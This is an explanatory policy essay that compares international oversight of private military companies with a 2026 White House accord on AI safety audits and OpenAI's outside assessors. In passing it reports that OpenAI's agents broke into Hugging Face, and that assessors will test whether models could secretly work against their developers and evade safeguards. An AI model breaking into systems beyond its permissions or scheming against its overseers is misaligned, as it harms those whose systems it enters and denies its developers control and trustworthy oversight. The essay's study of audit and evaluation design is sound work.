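The Montreux Document is an agreement between states about private military and security companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led its drafting, and seventeen states initially supported it, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan. It divides responsibility among the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. AI testing could use the same division. The developer's home state would control exports and security, the state that runs the tests would supervise its testers, and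 a state that hired a private evaluator would check the evaluator's work. The document creates no new legal duties, but it shows that American and Chinese officials could endorse the same text about private companies in a sensitive field.

The code of conduct goes further because an outside association supervises the companies. It certifies members, monitors their work, receives complaints, and can suspend or expel them. Companies, governments and civil society groups have equal numbers of seats on its board, so no company gains influence just by being large. The association's most serious penalty is expulsion, which matters only if members have something to lose. Swiss law requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to sign the code, and the US State Department has made membership of the association a condition of some contracts.

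Participation is the main problem. About 700 companies had signed the code by 2013, but fewer than 150 became founding members of the association that would check them. The voluntary code did little to restrain Wagner, a Russian mercenary company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Wagner stayed outside the system, and the Russian government found it useful. Russian officials denied any connection with the company for years, until President Vladimir Putin said in 2023 that the state had paid for it.

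President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, sets out four layers of checks:

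1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

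The signatories are also supposed to meet to set standards and best practices. The president's support doesn't protect those meetings from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for price fixing, although the companies argued that government officials had known about their scheme and approved of it.

All six signatories are American companies. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, are not among them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a shared auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two developers could both pass audits that examined different things. The Common Criteria members had a similar problem with firewalls before 2014.

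At a meeting with the government on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls by the end of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, while the board committees would only "aim" to meet by then. These dates let outsiders check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the audit is good. No penalty has been announced for missing the deadlines.

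OpenAI has published the most detailed plan for outside assessment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it named four assessors and linked their work to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
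- METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest training run of one kind.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will work alongside OpenAI's researchers to study models during training.

Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, which is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. An assessor that sells no competing model has less use for a developer's secrets, so OpenAI risks less by sharing them. Apollo's past conduct probably mattered as well, since it had already helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI ran on Claude.

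But OpenAI selected the assessors and decides what they see. An assessor that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to publish a damaging report. Chemical companies also choose and pay their laboratories, but the OECD's system adds government inspections, and the accord has no equivalent.

The American government could add one without waiting for a treaty. It could accredit auditors, require them to report serious findings to CAISI's successor as well as to the developer, and buy models only from companies that accept these terms. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. A foreign institute would then have some reason to rely on an audit of a model it could not test, especially if its own experts could inspect the auditors.
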